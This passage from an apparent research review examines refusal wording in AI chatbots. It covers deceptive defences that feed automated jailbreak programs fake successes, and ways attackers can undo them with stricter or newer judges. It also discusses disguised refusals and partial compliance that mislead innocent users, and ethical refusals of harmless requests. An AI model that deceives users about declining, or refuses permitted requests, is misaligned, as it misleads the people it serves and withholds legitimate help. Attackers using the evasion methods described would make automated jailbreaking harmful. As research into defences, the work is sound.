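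In tests by Gong and colleagues, ProAct lowered the rate by only 16 points, far less than in its developers' tests. The gap is hard to interpret because Gong and colleagues had an interest in the outcome and used a different target model and mostly different attacks.

Newer models may also benefit less from such a defence. When Gong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4o, the strongest attack succeeded 11.0% of the time without D-Judge and 2.6% of the time with it.

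### Variety or false signals?

The evidence suggests that these defences work by misleading the judge. If so, their results don't support using a pool of equivalent refusals. In an analysis of ProAct on AIR-Bench, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of failed attacks that ended because the program mistook a fake success for a real one. They reported an average of 69%, although the plain mean of the figures in their table is 74%.

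Soosahabi and Namsani also had six judges score disguised replies to 500 harmful requests. Depending on the judge, the average share of replies accepted as successes ranged from 43% to 98%. When the researchers dropped the follow-up question from the replies, one judge gave noticeably lower scores. The shorter replies still differed from request to request, so dropping the question had removed a sign of cooperation rather than variety.

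Rewording a plain refusal would probably do little against attack programs, judging by the scales they use to score responses. Gong and colleagues tested judges with scales of four, five and ten points, and all three scales put a refusal at the bottom, whatever its phrasing. If a judge recognizes ten versions of "I can't help with that" as refusals, it gives each a score of 1, and the prober learns the same thing every time.

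A false signal of failure also helps the defender, though less than a false signal of success does. A prober who mistakes progress for failure gives up good leads. Gong and colleagues tested this by training a second rewriter to make replies look *less* harmful than they were. Against the attack that had resisted D-Judge best, this version cut the success rate from 73.0% to 34.8%, compared with 17.0% for the usual version. It also made the attack run longer, for an average of 10.4 rounds of refinement instead of 7.6.

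Random errors in the scores might help too. Gong and colleagues suggest alternating between the two kinds of rewrite, but report no results. Randomized refusals would produce such errors only if the judge scored some refusals differently from others. A crude judge might do so for a while, as with the fixed phrase lists discussed earlier.

### What a plain refusal teaches

The case for all three defences assumes that ordinary refusals help a prober improve. Zhao and colleagues ran an attack program against a filter that refuses malicious requests. In an appendix, they report that the program's cumulative success rose from 12% at the first step to 26%, 36%, 80% and then 100% at the fifth. They conclude that accurate refusals guided the program until it got past the filter completely.

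According to the table's caption, however, the percentages cover only successful attacks, so their total had to reach 100%. They show how quickly those attacks got through, but not how often the filter failed. In the main results on one benchmark, where there was no filter, the same program succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts against three of the six models.

The timing of the successes is a little more informative. If a prober learned nothing and had the same small chance of success at every step, then of the attacks that succeeded within five steps, about 20% would have done so by the first step, 40% by the second, and so on up to 100% by the fifth. The reported figures start lower and jump at the fourth step, as they might if the program were learning. But Zhao and colleagues did not run comparison attacks in which the program couldn't see the refusals, so it may have learned from them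 or may simply have reached stronger methods after a few rounds.

Even if refusals do teach a prober something, the lesson may come from the decision, which varied wording doesn't hide.

### A prober who doesn't stop

Most of these tests end when the attack program records a success, which favours a defence that produces false successes. GPTFuzz stopped after an average of about 7 of a possible 50 attempts with misdirection, compared with about 36 with plain blocking. A person who opened the "successful" reply and found nothing usable could start the program again with most of the 50 attempts left.

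When Gong and colleagues let the strongest attack continue after the judge had awarded the top score, its success rate against D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. The rate without any defence was 73.0%, so the defence still provided about three quarters of its original protection. The researchers suggest that when many replies get similarly high scores, the prober can no longer tell which one to build on.

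Probers may also know about the defence. Soosahabi and Namsani tested this by giving PAIR a judge that was warned about misleading replies and had to confirm each claimed success on repeated trials. Verified successes against Vicuna rose from 0 to 2 out of 50. Plain blocking allowed 5 out of 50, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Misdirection still produced 35 false successes, so the warning didn't make the judge reliable.

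They also calculated the effect of combining six judges under increasingly strict rules. The share of disguised replies the group accepted fell from 71% to 8%, while the share of real successes it rejected rose from 3% to 18%. For a guard that misses 5% of harmful replies and a person who checks five candidates by hand, the upper bound on the prober's success rose from 0.29 to 0.88. A careful prober can therefore undo much of the disguise's effect, but doing so takes more computing and discards more real successes.

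Telling the judge about D-Judge's rewriting made little difference, but using a newer judge weakened the protection. When the strongest attack used GPT-4o as its judge, with the four-point scale, D-Judge cut the attack's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rate fell only from 65.2% to 34.8%. The protection depends on the weaknesses of the prober's judge, so it may shrink as judges improve.

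None of these defenses helps when the prober needs no feedback from the protected system. Gong and colleagues say that D-Judge is unlikely to work against prompts that someone has already perfected on another model. ProAct and misdirection have the same gap because they replace only what the system has caught, so a harmful answer that the guard misses reaches the prober unchanged.

### Who gets the disguised replies

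A guard that rarely makes mistakes can still send most of its disguised replies to innocent people, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them are malicious. The guard catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

There are then 1,000 malicious requests, and the guard catches 950 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. If the service disguises every refusal, it sends 5,945 disguised replies, 84% of them to people who did nothing wrong. The next table varies the assumptions but keeps the guard's catch rate at 95%.

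| Share of requests that are malicious | Share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Share of disguised replies that go to innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 84% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10% |

The rates are invented, and real services will differ. A tool that faces mostly automated attacks could be far from the first row. But for a general chatbot with few malicious users, the guard would have to flag fewer than about one in 9,500 legitimate requests to bring the innocent share below 10%.

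Soosahabi and Namsani point out that misdirection acts on the same mistakes as blocking, so it doesn't increase the number of people the guard wrongly flags. It does change what those people receive. Suppose a pharmacist asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the guard flags the answer. After a plain refusal, the pharmacist knows to look elsewhere. Contextual misdirection instead returns 200 words of friendly prose on roughly the right subject, which the pharmacist may take for an answer. ProAct returns a string of symbols and a false assurance that it contains what they asked for. The pharmacist would probably see that something was wrong, but not that the system had declined.

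D-Judge also rewrites answers to ordinary questions, which creates a different risk. If it removes "may" and "in some cases" from a reply about medicines, the facts stay the same, but the reader loses the warning that they don't always apply.

### What the claims of unharmed usefulness rest on

Zhao and colleagues say that ProAct has no effect on usefulness. Their evidence is that each of the two models they tested got the same score on IFEval with and without ProAct. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.

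ProAct changes a reply only after the model has refused, and a model has little reason to refuse IFEval's requests for short texts in a certain format. Token counts suggest that ProAct almost never changed a reply. It generated an average of 3.4 extra tokens on 100 IFEval tasks, about enough to report that the model had not refused, compared with 814 on malicious requests. The benchmark therefore shows that ProAct leaves a reply unchanged when the model answers. To learn how it affects innocent users, researchers would have to test legitimate requests that models tend to refuse by mistake and check whether people understood the replies.

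Soosahabi and Namsani say they did not study how misdirection affects innocent users, and they do not claim that it leaves a system's usefulness unharmed. They also say that clear refusals may sometimes be necessary as a warning or an explanation. They consider misdirection better suited to systems in which software agents interact with one another and no person reads the replies.

D-Judge rewrites every reply, so ordinary benchmarks can detect some of its drawbacks. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, GPT-4's average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34, and its writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25. Gong and colleagues suggest that these figures may understate the quality of the replies, because they trained D-Judge to change how judges react. On IFEval, which doesn't rely on a judge's opinion, scores fell by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither benchmark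 tests whether readers act less carefully after D-Judge removes the cautions.

Rewriting would also delay a 300-token reply by about two and a half seconds in ordinary use, at the speed Gong and colleagues report.

Other work on deceptive defences also focuses on the attacker. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes two new measures of how often such systems mislead attackers and how much of the attackers' resources they use up. A system could score well on both while misleading many innocent users.

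### Being open about a refusal

Disguised refusals also conflict with what some developers have promised about their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. Under its rule on declining, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons to itself but should make clear that it is declining, as a "transparent conscientious objector" would. The rule also excludes giving a deliberately poor answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

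A fixed, generated or randomized refusal can satisfy this rule even if it gives no reason, but a disguised one can't, because it hides what the rule requires Claude to disclose. The rule governs only what Claude itself writes, so a separate system like ProAct could let the model refuse honestly and then replace its message. The user would have no way of knowing, and the effect on them would be the same as if Claude had deceived them.

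In the October 2025 version of its published rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to being open when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, and says that users can always find a transparent experience in its own consumer products. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A refusal disguised as an answer would fit poorly with that heading.

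A company could announce that its system sometimes returns decoys, and still not reveal which replies they are. Soosahabi and Namsani think this uncertainty might deter attackers, who could no longer trust an apparent success. But honest users would read the announcement too, and anyone who then got a vague or mistaken answer might wonder whether the system had classified them as an attacker.

Defenders can reply that they don't owe an attacker an honest answer, and that computer security has long used decoys. They can also limit the harm by disguising refusals only after repeated malicious requests. Soosahabi and Namsani describe their strategy as one a system would switch to once it detected such a pattern. In their experiments, though, disguised refusals replaced every reply that the guard flagged, so the tests don't measure how well waiting for a pattern would work. Waiting might also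 weaken the defence. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of ProAct's strength to catching an attack early, when a single detection can end it.

Whether such a condition protects innocent users depends on how the guard's mistakes are distributed. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 people who send ten each, and 100 of them send only malicious requests. The service answers each person's first two flagged requests with a plain refusal and disguises the rest. The attackers receive about 750 disguised replies. If the wrong flags fall at random on everyone else, innocent users receive only one or two in total.

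But guards make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. A nurse who often asks about overdoses, or a researcher who studies computer viruses, may trigger one repeatedly. Suppose all the wrong flags fall on 1% of the innocent users, and the guard flags half of what they ask. The overall error rate is still 0.5%, but the 999 people in that 1% receive about 3,000 disguised replies. That is 80% of the total, only slightly below the 84% without the condition. Counting flags doesn't distinguish an attacker from someone whose job involves a sensitive subject.

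A defender could first try to establish the person's purpose. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes adding decoy replies and follow-up questions to the model's safe answer to draw out and confirm malicious intent. The nurse could clear up the misunderstanding by answering the questions honestly, but by then would already have seen a decoy.

If a service is confident enough to deceive a user after repeated flags, it could suspend the account instead. A suspended attacker may just open another account, whereas a convincing decoy might keep them busy for longer. But a nurse suspended by mistake at least knows that something has gone wrong and can appeal.

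## How does the wording of a refusal affect trust and perceived legitimacy?

Even an honest refusal disappoints the person who gets it, and its wording may affect what they think of the system afterwards. Most studies of this measure satisfaction or frustration. Trust is a longer-lasting judgement that the system will be competent and honest next time. Legitimacy is the belief that whoever made a rule had the right to make it and applied it fairly. People can resent a refusal and still think it legitimate, as drivers sometimes do with parking fines.

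Most of these studies vary both the content and the phrasing of refusals, so they can't show whether an AI system should refuse with the same sentence every time.

### Bare, explained and redirecting refusals

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of refusal: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. They ran one study on requests beyond the model's technical abilities and another on requests prohibited by policy. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles, and generally liked the diverting style.

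*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 480 people rated 3,840 replies. Each person put two requests to each of four chatbots, and each chatbot covered one sensitive area (danger, offensive language, false information or privacy). The requests were neutral, such as how to light a fire without matches. The researchers told participants to imagine either an innocent purpose, such as a camping trip, or a malicious one, such as destroying evidence. Each participant got four full answers and four refusals, with each refusal in a different style.

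In one of those styles, "partial compliance", the AI gives general information on the subject and leaves out specifics without telling the user. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
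| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Compared with a full answer, a bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, a 59% smaller drop. Across all seven scales that Zheng and colleagues analysed this way, the difference from a full answer was 59% to 84% smaller for partial compliance than for a bare refusal. Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by less than a point but transparency by about one and a half points.

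Partial compliance is close to a disguised refusal. Its content is true, but Zheng and colleagues say it creates an illusion of compliance. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason. The ratings therefore measure how open a reply seems, which may differ from how open it is. A developer who chose a refusal style from these ratings could end up with the kind of concealment that Anthropic's rule for Claude forbids.

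The coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' regression don't support their further conclusion that people with malicious purposes reacted worse to refusals than people with innocent ones. One group of participants got refusals only for malicious requests and the other only for innocent ones, so the regression can't separate the effect of a malicious purpose from the effect of the group. The individual coefficients have no clear meaning, but their sums still give the average rating for each kind of reply. Average satisfaction with a bare refusal was about 1.7 among people with an innocent purpose and 2.4 among those with a malicious one. For a refusal with a reason, the figures were 2.5 and 3.1, and for partial compliance both were 4.1.

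Going by these figures, participants minded an open refusal more when they had done nothing to deserve it. But they were playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how well they stayed in it.

### Moral and technical reasons

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied people's unscripted choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. Pasch trained a classifier to label the replies in 49,938 single-prompt comparisons. It distinguished refusals on ethical grounds from refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live prices.

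| Reply | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | not applicable |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Many of the remaining comparisons were ties. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the replies and their similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with about 21 for a technical one.

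Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the system but take an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. The wording of refusals may add to this sense of being judged. The linguistic analysis *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) found that chatbots' refusals tend to begin apologetically and then moralize.

Li and colleagues found an ethical reason in 70% of worded refusals to harmful prompts, so the most common kind of refusal may also be the one users like least. But Pasch's category of ethical refusals is broader than theirs. Pasch's labelling guide includes "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" when the question is how to hack a computer, although the sentence gives no reason. The 8% therefore covers bare denials as well as moral explanations, and voters may have disliked either or both.

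Voters were a little more forgiving of ethical refusals when the prompt was plainly objectionable. These refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. About 70% of ethical refusals were replies to unflagged prompts, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. This fits the pattern in Zheng and colleagues' figures, where people minded a refusal more when they had done less to deserve it.

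Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was also associated with a 9-point rise in the win rate, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with a 1.6-point rise. Pasch advises developers to avoid formulaic refusals, but these results favour refusals that address the request in more detail, and they don't show that varying the wording helps. Ten paraphrases of "I can't help with that" are all about as short, and as unrelated to the prompt, as the original. Each vote also concerned a single exchange, so voters couldn't tell from it whether the model always used the same sentence.

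### Repeated refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the number of refusals people saw in a single session. They showed 599 adults in the United States 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies prepared in advance. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were a mix of true and false answers.

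The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". Two of the four groups that saw refusals also got a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Refusals seen | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
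|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often.

Alternatively, people may have tired of reading the same explanation. Participants who saw two refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice. Repetition increased with the number of refusals, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

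People rated four bare refusals no worse than two, so there was no sign of such fatigue with these refusals. But the ratings were already close to the lowest possible score and had little room to fall.

The researchers attributed the version of the sentence with "I'm" to one model and the version with "I am" to another, and they report that outcomes didn't differ between the models. Few people would expect a contraction to matter, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of larger changes in phrasing.

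The study also measured trust by asking participants, after the last question, to rate the system on 13 items, including whether it seemed competent, reliable and trustworthy. The average ratings didn't differ detectably between the five groups, even though people disliked the individual refusals. But with about 120 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between two groups of less than a third of a point on the five-point scale.

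Refusing some questions didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate either. Participants apparently didn't take a refusal as a sign that the system answered only when it was sure. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Participants with a strong need for definite answers objected to refusals more than others did, and rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes refused.

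In these refusals, the system said it lacked knowledge and did not judge the user. The findings are therefore more relevant to trust in a system's competence than to whether people accept its rules.

### What it is like to be misread

In mental health conversations, a refusal can seem to judge the user. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. The study is too small to show how common these experiences are, but the interviews describe how people interpreted a refusal.

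One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what the company might do with what he had told it. Another user was thinking about the ritual use of a prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses for her. She found such replies insulting. A third said that the first refusals she received had made her feel ashamed.

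The survey results were less negative. Participants rated the effect of refusal scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to the midpoint of 4. Most of the scenarios came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so these ratings probably don't describe typical refusals.

In the interviews, users preferred refusals that attributed the limit to the system rather than to their own behaviour. One praised the companion app Replika for saying it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This fits the gap Pasch found between technical and ethical refusals. The stated reason also has to be true, though. If a company has banned the topic, blaming the app's inexperience misleads the user about why it won't answer.

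Professionals also warned that a person who already feels hopeless may take a refusal as proof that even a machine doesn't want to help. A refusal that seems neutral to the developer could therefore hurt some users, whether its wording is fixed or picked at random from a pool.

### Why people accept an unwelcome decision

Psychologists who study procedural justice ask why people accept decisions that go against them, often decisions by courts, police or employers. In the 1980s Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts. He found that fair treatment strongly influenced whether people saw these authorities as legitimate, independently of whether they got the result they wanted.

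Gerald Leventhal's rules for a fair procedure, from the same period, include treating people consistently, using accurate information and giving people a way to correct mistakes. Later researchers put more weight on explaining decisions and treating people with respect.

These ideas help explain the user studies. A bare refusal gives no explanation, while a moral lecture gives one but may seem disrespectful, particularly to someone who asked an innocent question. When the chatbot mistook a remark about ageing for a medical query, the user resented it for acting on wrong information. Several people in Tang and colleagues' study wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused, which would have let them correct the mistake.

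Consistency is the factor most relevant to the choice between fixed and randomized wording. In this research, it means treating similar cases alike. The library chatbot is consistent if it refuses every visitor who asks about a neighbour's loans, even if it draws each refusal at random from a pool of equivalent sentences.

Visitors can't see the rule, though, so they have to infer it from the messages. If two people compare their refusals and find different wording, they may suspect that the chatbot treated them differently. Generated refusals give them better grounds for suspicion, because the reasons may differ too. Consistent reasons probably matter more than consistent wording, but the user studies don't test this.

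The comparison with courts and the police is limited because people can switch chatbots more easily than they can choose another court. A chatbot also has no public authority, so some users may judge only whether it is useful and never ask whether its rules are legitimate. None of the studies here measured legitimacy directly. The nearest measure is Zheng and colleagues' rating of ethical appropriateness, which was 3.60 for a bare refusal and 4.51 for one with a reason.

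### Mechanical or arbitrary?

Refusals that always use the same wording could seem mechanical, as if the request hadn't been considered. Changing the wording could make refusals seem arbitrary, as if the rule had changed too. The same person could have both reactions.

Research on apologies gives some indirect support to the idea that stock phrases seem mechanical. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies for a chatbot's mistakes. The "rote" apology said only "I'm sorry" before the correction. An explanatory one also described how the mistake had happened, and an empathic one acknowledged its effect on the user.

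People generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favoured the empathic one when the chatbot had suggested careers based on a gender stereotype, and showed no clear preference when it had invented a citation. Ashktorab and colleagues define a rote apology as one that is fully scripted and triggered mechanically, but their participants did not receive the same apology repeatedly. The rote apology also had the least content, so participants may have objected to that rather than to its being scripted.

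One user Tang and colleagues interviewed described plain refusals as "corporate" and clearly different from the chatbot's usual voice. This also supports the prediction, although the user was describing a change of tone, not repeated wording.

There is even less evidence that varied wording seems arbitrary. The most relevant comment comes from a user in the same study who had received many "soft" refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere without plainly declining. She came to recognize the "boilerplate" in them, which she called camouflage because it made what was going on harder to understand. She preferred blunt refusals because she could tell from them that something she had said had set off the system.

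This is one person's view, and she complained that the refusals were hard to identify, not that they varied. A plain sentence picked at random from a pool would still have made clear to her that the chatbot was declining. But her experience suggests that heavy users learn a system's phrases, and that some of them value a message they can recognize at once.

Research on repeated messages from chatbots and voice assistants could help answer this question, but only if the messages were similar enough to refusals. People might enjoy varied greetings but distrust varied refusals, because new wording in a refusal could make them wonder whether a rule has changed.

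Either effect also requires someone to see more than one refusal. Suppose a service wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate requests at random, as in the earlier example. A person who sends ten a day gets a false refusal about once every 20 days and may not remember how the last one was worded. The nurse who often asks about overdoses is much more likely to notice a repeat or a change in wording. So are users of a company chatbot built for a narrow task, which may decline many ordinary questions.

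### How to test the wording alone

None of these studies isolates the effect of random versus fixed wording. Wester and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Pasch compared replies with different amounts of explanation or help. Zheng and colleagues also told the model that wrote their refusals to avoid templates and invent new phrasing each time, and each participant saw each style only once. Nahar and colleagues instead used a standardized refusal sentence so that they could study the number of refusals and the reasons. Li and colleagues analysed the wording but didn't test how it affected users' trust or sense of shame.

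In a suitable experiment, all participants would send the same 30 requests to the library chatbot, which would refuse the same six for everyone. Half the participants would get the same refusal sentence all six times, while the rest would get six different sentences in random order. Before the experiment, a separate group of readers would check that the six sentences meant the same thing and seemed equally polite.

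The researchers should assign each person in the fixed group one of the six sentences at random. If everyone in that group got the same sentence, and it happened to be the most likeable of the six, fixed wording would appear to work better when only that sentence did. With random assignment, each sentence would appear equally often in both groups, and the only difference would be whether it changed for a given person.

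Two of the six refusals should answer the same request, asked twice, because a change of wording is most likely to seem arbitrary when nothing else has changed. At the end, the researchers could also show each participant the refusal that another visitor got for the same request and ask whether the chatbot applied the same rule to both people.

Half of each group should also get a reason for the refusal, with the same meaning every time. If varied wording makes people suspicious only when no reason is given, developers could solve the problem by giving one. The fixed group would show whether people tire of reading an explanation six times in the same words.

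Researchers should ask participants at the end whether the chatbot seemed fair, respectful and trustworthy, and whether they accepted its decisions, because measuring satisfaction after each refusal wouldn't be enough. They should ask last whether participants noticed any change in the wording, to avoid drawing attention to it earlier.

If ratings varied as much as the overall ratings in Nahar and colleagues' study, the experiment would need about 360 people with each kind of wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take about 1,450 people with each. A developer could reasonably ignore an effect of 0.1, because adding a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points in the same study when refusals were rare.

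## Does the wording lead people to rephrase and try again?

Ratings of a refusal don't show whether people will ask again, since they may accept a refusal they resent or ask again after one they think is fair. Nahar and colleagues, for example, prepared all their replies in advance, so asking again would have changed nothing.

A user who gets a refusal can give up, explain a legitimate purpose, reword the request to get past the limit, or resend it unchanged. Logs of real conversations show roughly how common some of these reactions are, but provide little evidence about whether the refusal's wording affects them.

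### What users do next

The largest count comes from *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), which uses two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Kireyev kept only conversations whose first message had a raised score on OpenAI's moderation filter. Models in these logs sometimes refused a prompt and sometimes answered a nearly identical one. Kireyev treated this difference as luck, adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely. The other six showed no clear effect.

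A language model then classified the 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. The shares in the second column are out of the roughly 22,200 refused conversations in the thirteen samples.

| What the user did next in the conversation | Share of refused conversations | Share of non-empty messages after a refusal | Share of non-empty messages after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 86.3% | | |
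| Sent an empty message | 1.8% | | |
| Retried or rephrased | 7.0% | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalated, for example with role play or threats | 2.3% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 1.2% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained without retrying | 1.0% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanked the model, made small talk or did something else | 0.5% | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The 82.8% in the last column covers ordinary follow-ups, such as asking for a shorter version. Escalation and complaints, which were both much more common after a refusal, are better signs of a reaction to it.

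Most users ended the conversation after a refusal, but many would also have ended it after an answer. In the largest sample, from a version of GPT-4 Turbo, users sent another message after about 14% of refusals. Kireyev estimates that they would have done so about twice as often if the model had answered.

Users who leave a conversation may still try again by pasting the same prompt into a new one. In the three largest samples, Kireyev matched refused prompts with nearly identical ones that the model had answered, and in 77% to 84% of the pairs, both prompts came from the same internet address. Some of these users were probably trying again after a refusal, though Kireyev doesn't report which conversation came first.

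The figures are least informative about honest clarification, because "retried or rephrased" covers a nurse who explains her job, a prober who disguises a request and a person who pastes the same text twice. No published count appears to separate these cases, and the text alone often wouldn't be enough to distinguish them. For example, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who turned a refused question into a request for advice. ChatGPT supplied an outline, and then a sample response when the student asked for one. Depending on the assignment, the student may have found a legitimate way to get help or a way around the limit. Another student in the study replied to a refusal with a one-word insult and ended the conversation.

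Empty messages are the clearest case of users retrying a request without rephrasing it. They made up 41% of the messages after a refusal in one GPT-3.5 sample and at most 5.5% in any other sample. An empty message prompts the model to reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write.

Kireyev also compared short and long refusals. With GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced further messages by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, but the margins of error overlap. In the GPT-3.5 sample, where a typical refusal was 62 characters long, short refusals were associated with more messages, perhaps because of the empty resends. That result could also be due to chance. Refusal length wasn't randomized, and a model may refuse some kinds of request more briefly than others. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of length, or of rewording a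 refusal at the same length.

These users weren't typical, since both collections come from research-related sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may also differ for current models.

### Why new words might invite a retry

Varied wording could encourage retries. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* reports that students learned within a few encounters when to expect a refusal and roughly how ChatGPT would phrase it. Experienced users who recognize the wording can tell that the usual rule applies, but they might take new wording as a sign that the system has made a new decision and could be persuaded. This is conjecture, because no study here compares how often people retry after identically worded refusals and after varied ones.

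Whether a retry is likely to succeed is a separate question from whether the wording prompts one. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance *p*, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance *p* that an attempt succeeds | Average attempts needed | Success within 3 attempts | Success within 10 attempts |
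|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 27% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 0 | never succeeds | 0% | 0% |

In Kireyev's largest sample, one prompt asking for an episode of a children's cartoon with a hypnosis plot appears word for word in ten conversations. The model refused it nine times and wrote the episode once. Ten cases are too few to estimate *p*, but a value near 0.1 is consistent with them. Attempts within one conversation may not be independent, though, because the model's input also includes its earlier refusals.

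The refusal wording isn't part of the formula, so it can change only the user's guess about *p*, and therefore how long they keep trying. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the system never grants a request and that it grants it one time in ten. After ten refusals, the probability of the one-in-ten case falls from 50% to 26%, and many people would stop. If each refusal were worded differently, the user might not treat them as ten results of the same rule, and might keep going.

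Encouraging users to try again only wastes their time if the decision never changes. If the decision is unstable, fixed wording could lead an honest user to give up on a request that the system would have granted on the next attempt. The wording doesn't affect a program that resends every request 50 times, so any such effect would fall mainly on people. Making the decision stable would remove the reward for resending, regardless of how the refusal is worded.

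Repeating the same refusal may also cause problems. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes word-for-word repetition of a refusal as an "interactional dead end", where the user either escalates or stops. It recommends that a refusal acknowledge the user's position and offer a next step. Choosing from a pool of bare refusals would do neither, because it changes only the wording and not the content.

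Researchers could run a first test on existing logs. Some users who got two refusals in a row from the same model will have received the same sentence twice, and others two different ones, partly because of random sampling. After matching the requests as Kireyev did, researchers could compare how often each group tried a third time.

### Experiments with software agents

The most direct experiments on wording and retries involve AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made one of an agent's calls fail and varied the error message. In one set of tests, the message was about a limit on the number of calls. Repeating the call would have worked immediately, so only the agent's reading of the message could keep it from succeeding. The results are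 averages over five OpenAI models.

| Message after the failed call | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |

Naming the cause discouraged the agents from retries that would have succeeded, but they were still willing to retry after the vaguest message. The last two messages give nearly the same advice, but the agents could act only on the one that named a call, because they had no clock to time a wait.

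How agents respond to the wording can vary with the model and the questions. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave agents a search tool that could report finding nothing reliable. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen3-8B searched an average of 4.1 times per question when the message only explained the failure, and 1.7 times when it also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". On another set, it searched about once with either message. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed how often it searched and mostly answered from memory.

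In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that the same feedback led to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation.

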